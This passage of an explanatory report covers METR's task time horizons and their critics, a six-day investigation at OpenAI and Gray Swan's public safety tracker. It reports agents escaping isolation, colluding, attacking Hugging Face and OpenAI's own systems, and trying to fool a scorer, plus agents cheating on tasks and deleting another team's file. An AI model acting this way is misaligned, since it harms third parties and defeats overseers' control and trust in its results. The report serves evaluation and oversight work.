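Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, t / h is 1, so p is one half for any β.

Suppose a model tries four tasks 15 times each, with these invented results:

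| Time a skilled person needs | Successes out of 15 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 5 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 20% |

A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 passes through all four points. The model's time horizon is therefore one hour, although none of the tasks took an hour. On the same curve, the model succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take 15 minutes. Real results scatter around the curve. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

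They found that the horizon had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240). Growth then sped up. According to a January 2026 article for METR (2026), the horizon had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, compared with about 2.5 times at the old rate.

Models soon outgrew the tasks, and by May 2026 METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR added much longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still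 improving exponentially.

METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, though the newest models were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, Newsroom America reports.

### What the horizon leaves out

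In METR's January article, one of the measure's main authors listed its limits and complained that many people overstated its precision. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

A horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the test. For tasks that require a model to look at a screen and use a computer, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A four-hour horizon does not mean that a manager can hand over four-hour jobs, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

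Another problem, which is hard to remove, is that models may improve faster on the kinds of tasks METR can score automatically than on the rest of people's work. If a computer can score a task, a company can train its models on similar tasks through reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever behaviour earns a good score.

Outsiders have tested the statistics behind AI time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks turned out to be almost equally hard for models, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the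 recorded times people took to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The speed of progress on these tasks is therefore better established than any one model's horizon.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then let three outsiders spend six days in its offices, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations.

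METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer, not to steal the answers.

These facts conflict with the idea of machines plotting against humanity, because the agents were trying to get a better score. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, wrote in a summary with the same title that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Anyone who thinks such systems merely predict text also has to explain how hundreds of them cooperated for days, and why some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

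The investigators had planned to stay two days, but when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. They ended up with about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

OpenAI nevertheless set the investigation's scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and whether the company's safeguards had worked. Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as official air-crash investigators. METR had also asked for a more regular process in which, The Decoder reports, companies would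 log such incidents and examine the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work.

### Comparing models that anyone can use

On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, including tests of how well models refuse to help with chemical and biological weapons and how often agents cheat on ordinary work. The cheating test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each version five times (Faisal, 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

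Cheating rates varied widely across 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so the order of the best few models could depend on one or two scenarios, but the gap between the best and the worst is too large for that.

Such a comparison can help a business choose a model, and it gives companies a reason to compete on safety. But nobody else can repeat the test exactly, because Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's model ranked first. This is a good reason for another organisation to run a similar test, though it isn't evidence of bias in the results.

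### Who can refuse access

| Work | What it requires | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| British and American tests before release | Unreleased models | The companies, because testing is voluntary |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research and willing experts | Companies can keep results secret, and governments can withhold support |
| METR's time horizons | Mostly public models | The companies, for unreleased models |
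| METR's investigation at OpenAI | Offices, staff and internal records | OpenAI |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Mostly models on general sale | Hardly anyone |

Institutions that need less permission from a company learn less about what happens inside it. METR needed Anthropic's agreement to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted the summary without pay, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. Readers can't see what Anthropic changed, if anything.

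Voluntary access has still produced findings that companies would hardly have advertised, such as the 700 agents that joined the attack. A firm that wants customers and legislators to trust it has some reason to let evaluators in, but that reason is weakest when the firm has most to hide, which is the argument for compulsory access. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, and Amodei's pacing proposals would place evaluators inside laboratories by law.

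Governments can also redirect the institutes they fund, as both did in 2025. Both institutes kept testing for dangerous capabilities after the change, and published methods remain usable even if an institute is renamed. METR says that Inspect, testing software the British institute released for free in 2024, made its own evaluations easier to run. When a government drops a subject, though, another organization has to take it up. Gray Swan, a start-up, now lists bias among its nine risk areas, but it could change its priorities as easily as a government can.

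### One chart for promoters and alarmists

Good measurements can also fuel the dispute. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting METR's chart of time horizons, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. The same rising line can persuade investors that a product is growing and campaigners that time is running out. The chart's February 2026 update turned the mood "from feverish to panicked", according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). The chart has also influenced more sober work, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

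Estimates tend to lose their uncertainty as they spread. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. A threefold pace adds nearly seven times as much speed as a 1.3-fold pace. The forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied on this estimate in their post *Q3.5 Timelines Update* when they predicted that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. They gave METR's range near the start and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but the title referred to an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 and the subtitle was "Our timelines have shortened".

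Eleven days later, Naam (2026) argued the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google had published on the work AI does inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from whose work is timed, since Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software.

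METR could hardly have prevented these uses without withholding its results, which would have left both sides with only guesses. The figures have also made the disagreement more specific. Naam and the forecasters differ over how far success on self-contained, checkable tasks carries over to work inside a laboratory. Companies could help settle this by timing their own staff and outside contractors on the same internal tasks, then giving those tasks to the models.
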